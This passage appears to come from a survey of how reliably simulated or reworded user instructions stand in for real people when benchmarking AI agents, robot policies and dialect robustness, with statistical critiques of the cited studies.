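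The results apply only partly to agent evaluation. The assistants wrote text and used no tools, and the main measure was a rating, not a completed task. The 27 groups differ in difficulty as well as assistant, so if people and the simulator both give lower ratings on hard problems, the correlation rises even when the simulator can't tell the assistants apart. On writing tasks, people rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so a simulator could get much of its agreement with human ratings just by recognising those two. The higher correlations also depend on descriptions drawn from each worker's real conversation, which a developer won't have before running a human study.

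### Whether rankings of agents survive

Zhou and colleagues consider simulators suitable for broad comparisons between models. Neither τ-bench study can confirm this, because the participants in each interacted with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulators kept roughly the same order on the index. However, this repeat ranked simulators rather than agents, and it involved no new human conversations.

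Some evidence on rankings comes from other kinds of work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* compared nine agents that build things such as web apps and games. A language model labelled users' reactions in about 1,000 real sessions per agent as satisfied or dissatisfied, and these labels provided the human ranking. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the human ranking (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely but matched the order of only 26 pairs ($\tau$ = 0.44). On a measure that combines the order of the agents with the distances between them, the simulator from τ²-bench scored 33 out of 100, against 57 for the one from *SimulatorArena*.

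*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models help people manage emotions. The rankings from two simulators correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. The main trend was the same, but a few models moved several places. Each simulator also inflated its own model's score, which can change the order.

Both comparisons rank agents by how favorably people or simulators judged them, which may not match how often the agents complete their tasks. *GAUGE* (2026) found that approval was unrelated to task success in customer-service evaluations, which is consistent with the mismatch between participants' judgments and τ-bench's scores. None of these studies therefore shows whether tool-using agents rank the same by success rate when people replace the simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller noted in October 2026 that answering this would take human studies with several agents.

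As a cheaper check, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and report whether the agents rank in the same order. The smaller the human set, the larger the difference between agents has to be for the study to detect it. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 human conversations for one agent. Even with that many for each of two agents, a study would reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more.

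## Experiments that reword instructions to robots

When a person replaces a simulated customer, the customer's wording, mistakes and patience all change together. Experiments with robots can isolate the effect of wording, because the robot receives one instruction before it moves. A researcher can change a few words of that instruction, keep the scene and the goal the same, and run the task again.

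The agents in these experiments are vision-language-action models, which robotics researchers also call policies. A small difference in where an object stands can decide whether the robot grasps it, so researchers run each wording many times from a fixed set of starting layouts. With $n$ runs of each of two wordings, the difference between their success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ has a standard error of about

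$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

With 50 runs of each wording and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 10 percentage points, so only a gap of about 20 points or more can be clearly distinguished from chance. Using the same layouts for both wordings reduces the noise somewhat.

Almost all of this work uses simulators. LIBERO has 130 tabletop tasks, such as putting a moka pot on a stove. Most studies use four groups of ten tasks: Spatial, where the instruction identifies one of two black bowls by its position; Object, where it names a grocery item; Goal, where ten different goals share one scene; and Long, where the tasks take more steps. SIMPLER recreates real robot tests, including one in which an arm has to put a carrot on a plate.

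### Single words that decide the outcome

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested the policy π0 on SIMPLER and π0's successor, π0.5, on LIBERO. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of runs when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate". On one SIMPLER task, π0 put an eggplant on a sponge 69% of the time if the instruction called the eggplant purple and 8% if it didn't. In another case, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points.

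Watts and Cui searched for such cases with a language model, which read phrasings that already had scores and proposed sets of phrases that differed by one edit. They then ran each phrase 72 times with π0 or 50 times with π0.5, and kept a set if its best and worst phrases differed significantly (p < 0.05). For π0.5 they also required a gap of at least 18 points. They discarded eight of the 23 sets they found for π0.5 because a vague word such as "bottle" could have referred to more than one object in the scene.

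A test at this level flags about one pair in 20 even when the wording makes no difference. Watts and Cui did not correct for this, so among the 426 pairs they tried with π0.5, chance alone would produce about 21 significant results. Chance can't explain a gap of 98 points over 50 runs, but it could explain most of the swings on tasks outside π0.5's fine-tuning (its final round of training on LIBERO). Only 5% of pairs met the criteria on those tasks, compared with 44% on tasks in the fine-tuning.

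These swings show how much a word can matter, but they don't show the typical effect because the search was for extreme cases. They are also hard to predict. When "dish" replaced "plate", π0 dropped 19 points and π0.5 dropped 56, but describing the eggplant as "purple" raised performance by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

#### The best possible wording

Watts and Cui also estimated how well a policy could do if every instruction suited it. For each task, a language model wrote 16 rewordings in each of three rounds, and after each round it was given the robot's success rate with each rewording to guide the next. The highest of several dozen noisy scores is partly due to luck, a problem that also affected the choice of tasks in *Lost in Simulation*. Watts and Cui therefore ran π0 again with the best-scoring rewordings, including on six layouts that had not been used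 to choose them, and the gain remained.

With the original instructions, π0 scored 21 points lower on tasks that named objects missing from its training vocabulary than on tasks with familiar names. The best wording reduced this gap to 3 points. Much of the problem was therefore what the instructions called the objects, but a developer who saw only the original scores could easily have concluded that the robot couldn't handle new objects.

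### Phrasings from people and from a model

The part of the study most useful for judging generated instructions compares several sources of wording on the same 12 SIMPLER tasks, using an unmodified π0. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote everyday phrasings from an image of the scene, and also some deliberately convoluted ones. The human phrasings came from a survey with 37 responses. Respondents watched a video of the robot completing each task and wrote how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. Watts and Cui kept these phrasings as written, including typing errors.

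| Source of wording | Phrasings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical instructions | 12 | 36.1% |
| Everyday phrasings by Gemini | 186 | 26.0% |
| Convoluted phrasings by Gemini | 72 | 24.5% |
| People | 363 | 23.0% |

The success rate fell by 13.1 points from canonical to human wording and by 10.1 points from canonical to everyday model-written wording. The model-written set reproduced 77% of the drop seen with human wording ($10.1/13.1$). Testing with the model's everyday phrasings would have overestimated success with these people by 3 points, compared with 13 for the canonical instructions alone. People's ordinary requests were also slightly harder for the robot than the ones Gemini had deliberately made convoluted.

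The figure of three quarters is uncertain because each task has only one canonical phrase, and Watts and Cui warn that this makes their canonical results statistically weak. Adding "purple" changed the success rate on one task by 61 points. If a different canonical phrase had an equally large effect on one task, the average over the 12 tasks would move by 5 points. The model-written set would then have captured 63% of the drop if the canonical rate were 31.1%, or 83% if it were 41.1%.

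The 3-point gap between the human-written and model-written sets doesn't depend on the canonical phrases, but it is small. If success rates for phrasings of the same task have a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points and could be due to chance. Tasks with more phrasings also count for more in each average, so the two sets may weight the tasks slightly differently.

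The respondents were acquaintances of the authors, and the 23.0% combines what they would say to a child, an adult and a robot. Watts and Cui don't break the results down by dialect. But their method avoids a weakness of the τ-bench studies, where participants could borrow words from a written task description. These respondents saw only a video, so they had to name the objects themselves.

#### Testing a remedy on each set

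Developers also use benchmarks to decide whether a change to an agent is worthwhile. Watts and Cui tested one such change, rewriting each instruction before it reached the robot. They gave Claude thousands of scored phrasings and had it derive 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another language model then applied the rules to new instructions. The table shows the relative improvement in π0's success rate over no rewriting and over rewriting under a single generic rule.

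| Rewriting model | No rewriting: human set | No rewriting: model-written set | Generic rule: human set | Generic rule: model-written set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +21.7% | +20.5% | +11.2% | +4.7% |
| Gemini | +20.3% | +17.8% | +9.3% | +6.7% |
| Qwen | +25.2% | +16.1% | +6.0% | +7.3% |

A developer would conclude from either set that rewriting with the rules helps. The benefit looks larger on the human set partly because the starting rate there is lower. But Claude's rewriting added about 5.0 percentage points on the human set and 5.3 on the model-written set, and Gemini's added about 4.7 and 4.6. Only Qwen's gains differed much between the sets, at 5.8 and 4.2.

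Results differ between the sets on finer comparisons. Compared with no rewriting, Qwen helped most on the human set and least on the model-written one. Claude's rules improved on the generic rule by more than twice as much on human phrasings as on model-written ones, where the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). For Qwen, the rules helped slightly more on the model-written set. These differences may be noise, since Watts and Cui didn't test whether the gains differ between sets, and the human set has about twice as many phrasings, which makes it easier to reach significance. But a developer with only the model-written set might have dropped Claude's rules.

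### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy can keep the same score when its instructions are reworded either because it understands all the wordings or because it doesn't use the instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot still reached for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements. They call this stability "illusory robustness", although their introduction also describes the same policies as severely sensitive to small paraphrases.

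Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied the camera, the lighting, the instruction and four other conditions. They found policies largely insensitive to language and concluded that the policies tend to ignore it. However, *LangGap* (2026) puts the drop in success from LIBERO-Plus's language changes at 25.3%. That is small only compared with the effect of changes such as a new camera position, which could cut success from 95% to below 30%.

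Separating the results by task group resolves most of the contradiction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still completed 43.4% of the Object tasks, but only 2.2% of the Goal tasks, where the correct goal, one of ten, can't be determined from the scene.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured this dependence by giving the robot the instruction for a different task while still checking for the original goal. If a policy succeeds at a rate $c$ with the correct instruction and $w$ with the wrong one, the share of its success that depends on language is

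$$L = \frac{c - w}{c} .$$

On the Object tasks, $L$ was 2% for a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, which still fetched the original item 96% of the time when told to fetch the wrong one. On the Goal tasks, its $L$ was 100%. If a paraphrase misleads a policy no more than an instruction for another task does, it can lower the success rate by at most $L \times c = c - w$. OpenVLA-OFT therefore had only about 2 points to lose on the Object tasks. Paraphrasing measurably lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on the Goal tasks, by 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively. The original OpenVLA, an older policy that relied on the instruction almost everywhere, lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points depending on the task group.

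A comparison of generated and human instructions therefore needs tasks that the robot can't complete without the instruction. On LIBERO's Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT would score about the same with human phrasings, model-written phrasings or random letters, so similar scores would not be evidence that the generated phrasings are realistic.

Watts and Cui's results for π0.5 show that a policy can be sensitive to wording even when several wordings give similar success rates. On LIBERO tasks outside its fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded 52% of the time with canonical wording, 50% with everyday model-written wording and 48% with convoluted wording, but searching for the best phrasing raised the rate to 66%. On tasks inside the fine-tuning, convoluted wording cut its success from 97% to 47%.

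### Different paraphrases, different rankings

Even on tasks that require language, the measured loss from rewording depends on how the paraphrases were made. LIBERO-Para, a benchmark from 2026, rewords the ten Goal tasks in 4,092 test runs. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that 870 runs change the wording of the action, 259 change the name of an object, and 2,963 change both. OpenVLA-OFT loses about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, compared with 10.4 on Li and colleagues' paraphrases of the same tasks. Li and colleagues had told their language model to preserve every object reference, whereas most of the loss on LIBERO-Para comes from changes to object names. This fits the "hot plate" and "dish" results. A set of paraphrases that varies only the verbs and sentence structure would miss much of the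 difficulty that arises when users have their own word for an object.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six policies on both LIBERO-Para and the language part of LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus rewordings also come from a language model (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2026).

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, language | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
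| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 67.0% | 51.2% |

With canonical wording, the six policies' success rates are within 1.6 points of each other. The gaps are much larger on both sets of paraphrases, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. The same policies rank first and last on both sets, but the order in between differs. Cosmos Policy is second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para, while GR00T-N1.7 moves from fifth to third. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.60, and average success is 13.5 points lower on LIBERO-Para than on LIBERO-Plus.

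Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the way each benchmark constructs its paraphrases. But LIBERO-Plus uses all four groups of tasks and LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal tasks, so a policy that can do the other three groups without the instruction would score higher on LIBERO-Plus even if both benchmarks paraphrased instructions the same way. Some ranks are also nearly tied. Cosmos Policy is ahead of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 for second place by 0.05 points, and Wang and colleagues mark both models' results as awaiting verification. The comparison is good evidence that a single score for "language robustness" is unreliable, but weaker evidence about which kind of paraphrase is responsible.

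#### Faults in generated wording

Generated paraphrases may also change the task. Li and colleagues used a second language model to check that each paraphrase meant the same as the original. One author then read the 240 paraphrases used in the tests and judged that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the task. Excluding these kept every estimated loss within its original margin of error, so altered tasks don't explain the robots' failures. Still, a benchmark that relied on the automatic check alone would have counted some failures against the robot when the paraphrase described a different task.

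LIBERO-Plus had a more basic fault. Its software added settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to the end of 84.7% of the instructions, mostly in tests of cameras, lighting and other visual conditions. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) removed this text and reran ten policies. Two versions of SmolVLA, a small policy, improved by up to 51.7 points, while no other policy changed by more than 8.2. On the Object tasks, π0 led one SmolVLA version by 36.5 points with the stray text but trailed it by 12.4 points after the text was removed.

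Ordinary words can have a similar effect. Adding two neutral words to the standard Object instructions cut the same SmolVLA version's success rate by 76 points. Yet when Ide and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task, it usually did that task, so its behavior did depend on the instruction. Real users often add words that don't change the task, but RT-1's templated commands don't even include "please".

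### Training on paraphrases

Yin and Zhang traced part of the problem to how policies use instructions. They gave the VLA-Adapter policy paraphrased instructions and compared the resulting movements with those for each of the ten canonical Goal instructions. The closest match was the right task in 67.5% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. They then replaced the paraphrase's internal signal with the canonical instruction's, just before the last stage of action generation. This raised success on a set of test runs from 60% to 96%. The policy had evidently kept much of the paraphrase's meaning, but the part that controls the arm worked reliably only with the signal from familiar wording.

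The usual remedy is to train on more wordings. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on the same robot demonstrations for the Spatial tasks, but replaced the ten original instructions with 210 model-written phrasings. Before this training, paraphrasing an instruction lowered success by 38.0 points. Afterwards, success was 2.0 points higher with paraphrases than with the original wording, a difference within the margin of error. A copy given the same amount of extra training on the original instructions still lost 32.0 points, so most of the improvement came from the varied wording. The policy trained on the new phrasings still relied on the instruction, since it failed almost every time when given the wrong one.

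In *In-Context VLA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how many wordings such training needs. Their system adds short descriptions of the scene to the robot's input, such as where the gripper is relative to a mug. They trained it with 1 to 48 templates for each description. Success with the original instructions was close to its maximum with very few templates, but success with reworded instructions kept rising until about 24 and then levelled off. Rewording the instructions lowered success from 95.8% to 77.2% after training with one template, but only from 97.4% to 94.6% after training with varied templates. The templates reworded the scene descriptions, not the instructions, so 24 is at most a rough guide to how many wordings instruction training needs. More unusual test paraphrases might also have shown gains beyond 24.

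Li and colleagues' policy also did well on phrasings held out of its training, with no measurable loss. But a language model wrote those too, and Li and colleagues say that human phrasings would be a stronger test. Watts and Cui's results suggest that the difference may matter. Training their version of π0 on rewordings raised its success on everyday requests by 20% in relative terms, but it still did much worse with people's phrasings than with the canonical ones.

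## Experiments that change the style or dialect of a request

In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers, but the study can't show how much of the gap came from dialect. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers take a request with a known correct outcome, rewrite it in another style or dialect, and run the system again. They have done this with email assistants and many question-answering tests. Programs or language models produced most of the rewrites, so the results depend partly on how closely the rewrites match what speakers write.

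### Dialects have regular grammar

In AAVE, "she be studying" means that she usually studies, and "she studying" means that she is studying now. AAVE speakers can leave out "is" roughly where standard English allows the short form "'s", so they keep it in "I know where she is". In Colloquial Singapore English, "John give his boss scold" means that John's boss scolded him. In Indian English, verbs like "understand" can take the "-ing" form, as in "I am understanding".

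Dialect features can carry information that an agent needs. An AAVE speaker who tells technical support that "the app be crashing" means that it crashes repeatedly, while "the app crashing" means that it is crashing now. An agent that treats "be" as a typing error misses this difference.

Linguists have catalogued 235 such features in an atlas called eWAVE and rated how widespread each one is in 75 varieties of English. Most of the experiments in this section draw on the atlas.

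### How Multi-VALUE rewrites a sentence

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, turned 189 of the atlas's features into rules for converting standard English into 50 dialects. The program first parses a sentence to find its verbs, subjects and objects. If the sentence contains the construction that a rule needs, the program can apply the rule. To produce the Singapore passive, for example, it does the following:

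1. Find a passive verb, its subject and the person who performs the action, as in "John was scolded by his boss".
2. Put "give" after the subject.
3. Add the person who performs the action, "his boss".
4. End with the basic form of the verb, "scold".

The program always applies features that the atlas rates as obligatory in a dialect. It applies rare ones 30% of the time and those in between 60% of the time. If ten features could apply to a message, of which two are obligatory, four are in between and four are rare, the program will make $2 + 0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 4 = 5.6$ changes on average. Feature density is the share of possible changes that the program makes, so at full density it would make all ten. Few people write at full density, and speakers use more or fewer features depending on whom they are addressing. Many also switch to standard English for part of a conversation.

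Ziems and colleagues had 72 people judge about 19,000 sentences converted into their own dialects. Of the 92 rules with enough judgments, 74 were correct more than 95% of the time, and none fell below 81%. But the same people accepted only 66% of the converted Indian English questions in full. Even if each change is correct 95% of the time, a question with eight changes is entirely correct only 66% of the time ($0.95^8$).

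Even perfect grammar rules would leave out much of a dialect. Ziems and colleagues excluded vocabulary because it doesn't follow general rules, so the program can't supply regional words, including those that change what a task means. The atlas's spellings come from linguists who transcribed speech, and speakers may type differently. The rules also miss habits of phrasing. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAVE speakers to rewrite test questions by hand, and the speakers changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up".

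### The same email request in 14 versions

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, ran the most direct test of style and dialect with agents. They varied five aspects of style: directness, formality, length, emotion and grammaticality. GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten versions of every request, one at each end of each scale. Four of these (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) were plain rewordings that served as controls. The indirect version hints at what the user wants, for example by mentioning a missing detail instead of asking for it. Multi-VALUE produced four more versions, one each in Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English.

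To keep the task the same, the researchers used a program to reject any version that lost a number or a protected detail such as an address. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each version kept the meaning of the original request. It also judged whether each style rewrite had the intended style, while dialect versions had to show at least two features from the atlas. Two of the researchers independently labeled whether 120 of the style rewrites kept their meaning, and they agreed on every one. They didn't include dialect versions in this check.

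The researchers used three benchmarks. EnronQA has 400 questions about a person's email archive. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which the agent can call 28 tools. The agent succeeds only if it makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. WorkBench has 90 email tasks, scored on the final state of a simulated office. The table shows how each version changed GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate, in percentage points. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

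| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Plain rewordings (average of four) | −0.1 | −3.6 | −0.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Long-winded | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Learner errors | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
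| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Chen and colleagues made 42 such comparisons without correcting for their number. They found 16 significant results, where chance alone would produce about two. The effects of indirect and formal requests on the two agent benchmarks are too strong to be due to chance, but a weaker result, such as the one for Singapore English on WorkBench (p = 0.047), could be. ToolTalk's estimates are also imprecise because it has only 50 conversations. Its 95% interval is −23 to −6 points for formal requests and −13 to +4 for casual ones.

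The controls show that rewording alone can hurt performance. Shortening the requests was meant to be neutral, but it lowered success on ToolTalk by 9.0 points, perhaps because many of ToolTalk's instructions were already terse.

#### Agents left work undone

Indirect and formal requests mostly made the agents do too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 percentage points with indirect requests and 10.3 with formal ones. The rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly in either case.

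On WorkBench, the agent made no tool call in 0.4% of tasks with the original wording and in 12.2% with formal wording. This increase accounts for nearly all of the drop in its success rate. Unwanted changes to the simulated office also fell, from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks, because the agent can't change anything without calling a tool. With indirect requests, the agent usually started work, but its calls matched the expected ones less well.

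τ-bench's airline tasks would hide some of these failures, because an agent can pass many of them by doing nothing. The two benchmarks here have the opposite bias. In ToolTalk, the next turn follows the recorded conversation whatever the agent said, so a user can't answer a clarifying question. An agent that sensibly asked what an indirect request meant would count as having failed to act.

Some of the indirect requests may also have been unclear. Only 64 of the 90 that GPT-5.4 mini wrote for WorkBench passed all the checks, mostly because hiding the request often also hid which record to change. The reported 10.7-point loss covers all 90 tasks, which makes it harder to interpret.

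#### Formal requests did more harm than casual ones

In this experiment, formal wording lowered the agent's score by 13.9 points on ToolTalk and 12.2 on WorkBench, while casual wording lowered it no more than a plain rewording did. This goes against the common worry that generated instructions are too polished and so make tests too easy. The casual versions were all in lowercase and used abbreviations such as "lmk". On WorkBench, they reduced the match between the agent's tool calls and the expected ones by 15 points, but the agent reached the correct final state almost as often. Kim and colleagues' coding agents did equally well with casual rewrites that kept all the information.

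The casual versions had to keep every detail of the original, so they test the effect of tone, not of the missing information that makes many real requests hard. If a simulated customer is both formal and thorough, its formality may therefore make a test harder while its thoroughness may make it easier. For example, when GPT-4o played τ-bench's customers, it was far more polite than people but also gave fuller answers.

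Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do worse when rewording a request changes its main verb. For example, "Delete the 3 pm meeting" might become "I was hoping you could delete the 3 pm meeting", where the main verb is "hoping". On ToolTalk, the original main verb was kept in 55% of casual turns, 27% of formal ones and 5% of indirect ones, which is consistent with the drops in performance. The explanation fits WorkBench less well, because long-winded requests kept the main verb slightly less often than formal ones (14% against 16%) but lowered the success rate by only 1.9 points.

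The prompt for formal rewrites may explain part of the loss. It describes the user's text as a question about an email and suggests openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check", which could make a command sound like a request for information. If so, some of the loss comes from this particular formal style, and a terse professional email might not cause it.

#### Dialect at full density

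Chen and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to apply every dialect feature at full density, which they call a deliberate worst case, not an estimate of typical use. The 14.7-point loss with Indian English on ToolTalk shows that the agent can fail because of grammar alone, since the names, times and other details were unchanged, but Indian users wouldn't necessarily see the agent fail that much more often. Chen and colleagues didn't test lower densities. These would probably cause smaller losses, since Lin and colleagues found that losses on reasoning tasks generally grew with density.

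The results also depend on the model. Black South African English made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra on ToolTalk but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 18.0 points. None of the four dialects significantly affected a third model, Kimi K2.6. A developer can't conclude from one model's results that a dialect is easy or hard for agents in general.

Differences like these can distort comparisons between agents. GPT-5.6 Terra led Kimi K2.6 on ToolTalk by about 13 points with the original wording, but by only about 5 with Indian English and 3 with formal requests. It stayed ahead in each case, but the smaller lead might change the decision of a developer weighing the better agent against a cheaper one.

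Chen and colleagues also compared dialect with learner errors that GPT-5.4 mini generated. On EnronQA, the dialects together lowered scores by 3.0 points and the errors by 1.8. The researchers take this as a hint that dialect does harm beyond that of isolated errors. On the agent benchmarks, however, the errors did more harm than the dialects. The errors lowered scores by 9.3 points on ToolTalk and 4.1 on WorkBench, compared with averages of 7.6 and 2.5 for the four dialects.

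#### Loss in the search step

In EnronQA, the system first searches the archive and then answers from the emails it found, so Chen and colleagues could see which step failed. With keyword search, long-winded questions lowered the score by 26 points because the padding pushed the correct email out of the top five results. A better search method reduced that loss to 3 points, but indirect and dialect questions still lowered the score because the model often answered wrongly even when the search had found the correct email.

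### Question answering in dialect

Most other experiments on dialect use questions with a single answer and no tools. They provide less evidence about agents, but they cover more dialects and many more items.

The task closest to a tool call is turning a question into a database query, which is similar to what an agent must do to look up an order. When Ziems and colleagues tested this task, their best model, a version of the older T5, wrote the exact query for 71.7% of questions in standard English, 62.9% in Indian English and 60.7% in Singapore English.

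*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied Multi-VALUE at its default frequencies to larger tests. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dialect | BoolQ, Mistral 7B | BoolQ, GPT-4o mini | MMLU, Mistral 7B | MMLU, GPT-4o mini |
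|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English (accuracy) | 85.4% | 87.7% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| African American English | −2.8 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Indian English | −4.2 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Singapore English | −5.6 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

These losses are modest, but the paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to 20%. That figure comes from a separate analysis of only the questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100%, so it can only fall, and lucky guesses are likely to change. This can be misleading. For example, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, answered 34.1% of MMLU questions correctly in both standard and Singapore English, but it lost 21.6 points in the restricted analysis.

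Pan and colleagues also applied grammar rules one at a time. Dropping "the" rarely mattered, while moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered every model's performance. They singled out three rules: using "it's" in place of "there's" (as in "it's some food in the fridge"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all" for "you". In each dialect where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's total effect. This analysis again used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so part of the shared effect may come from answers that would have changed after any edit. Still, if a few rules cause most of the drop in performance, developers could help speakers of several dialects at once by training models on those constructions.

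#### Questions that speakers rewrote

Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers, including computer scientists for the coding tasks, to rewrite 1,216 questions on coding, maths, logic and planning instead of using rules. A second AAVE speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. The speakers identified themselves as AAVE speakers, and the researchers didn't require them to disclose their backgrounds.

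The models' average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the original questions to 52.9% on the AAVE versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 86.5% to 81.0%, and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, dropped from 89.2% to 86.6%. GPT-4o had the largest loss, from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four fifths of that came from the planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. It lost 5 points or less on each of the other three kinds of question. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its planning accuracy in AAVE rose to 66%, and its overall loss shrank to 4.3 points. Asking models to restate the question in standard English first also helped, but their accuracy on the AAVE questions stayed below their unaided accuracy on the originals.

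In one coding task, a request said "you gon' write a python function", followed by a name for the function. GPT-4o took this as a general remark and didn't use the name. An agent could plausibly make the same error. A program that looks for the function by name would mark the answer wrong, even if the code worked.

#### Vietnamese dialects

Almost all of this evidence is about English. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), people from six regions of Vietnam rewrote 400 questions and short texts in their own dialects. Accuracy across ten models fell by 2.8 points on average, but the change varied widely by region. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points with the dialect of the area around Hue and 4.7 with that of Nghe An and Ha Tinh, while it rose by 0.4 points with Northern Vietnamese, on which the written standard is largely based.

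Tran and colleagues picked items with many words that differ between regions, so losses on ordinary text are probably smaller. Some of the loss may also come from changed meanings, because reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites lost the original meaning and another 21% kept it only partly. The strongest model, GPT-4o, lost no more than 2 points in any region.

### Language models as writers of dialect

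A developer could use a language model instead of rules, either by asking it to write in a dialect or by giving a simulated user a persona prompt that names one. This could in principle supply the vocabulary and phrasing that rules leave out. *EnDive* (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences for each of five dialects and had it convert existing test questions, partly because Multi-VALUE's conversions succeeded much more often for some dialects and data sets than for others. Lin and colleagues object to using models as translators because the models may have the same biases that the test is supposed to reveal.

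*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that models handled regional words and spelling fairly well but kept returning to standard American grammar, even when the prompt told them not to. The researchers had to apply the grammar rules one by one. The words and spelling also needed some corrections. Models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and gave British spellings to Filipinos, who use American ones.

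The atlas was also a poor guide to how people type. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate how common each grammatical feature is in users' messages, and these ratings matched the atlas's only 34% of the time. In one Irish example, an earlier method based on the atlas produced "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic. The new version used "ye" and replaced "linen closet" with "hot press". Native speakers preferred the new dialogues to the earlier method's in about 99% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the linguists' corrections help, but it doesn't show that the new dialogues resemble what speakers write, because both sets were generated.

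Oh and colleagues used their dialogues to build DialectLLM-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must identify which of nine dialects a conversation is in, or pick the reply that fits the dialect. The best of the 17 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, were right about 70% of the time. None reached 40% on Canadian English, which they often misclassified as American. Choosing a reply from a list is easier than writing one, so a simulated customer that can't recognise Canadian English is unlikely to write it convincingly.

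#### Understanding without producing

A model can understand a dialect and still be unable to write it. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 20 million tokens of text and transcribed speech from 18 varieties of English. They then trained the models to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English, using Standard English answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into the dialect. The last stages of training visibly changed how the models wrote but hardly affected their scores on tests of understanding. Scores on such tests are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can play a customer who speaks the dialect.

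People who knew the varieties compared answers from one of the models, Llama, before and after the dialect training. Leaving out ties, they judged the trained version more dialectal in 84% of cases for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance. Only two people judged each variety, and they often disagreed, especially about Australian English.

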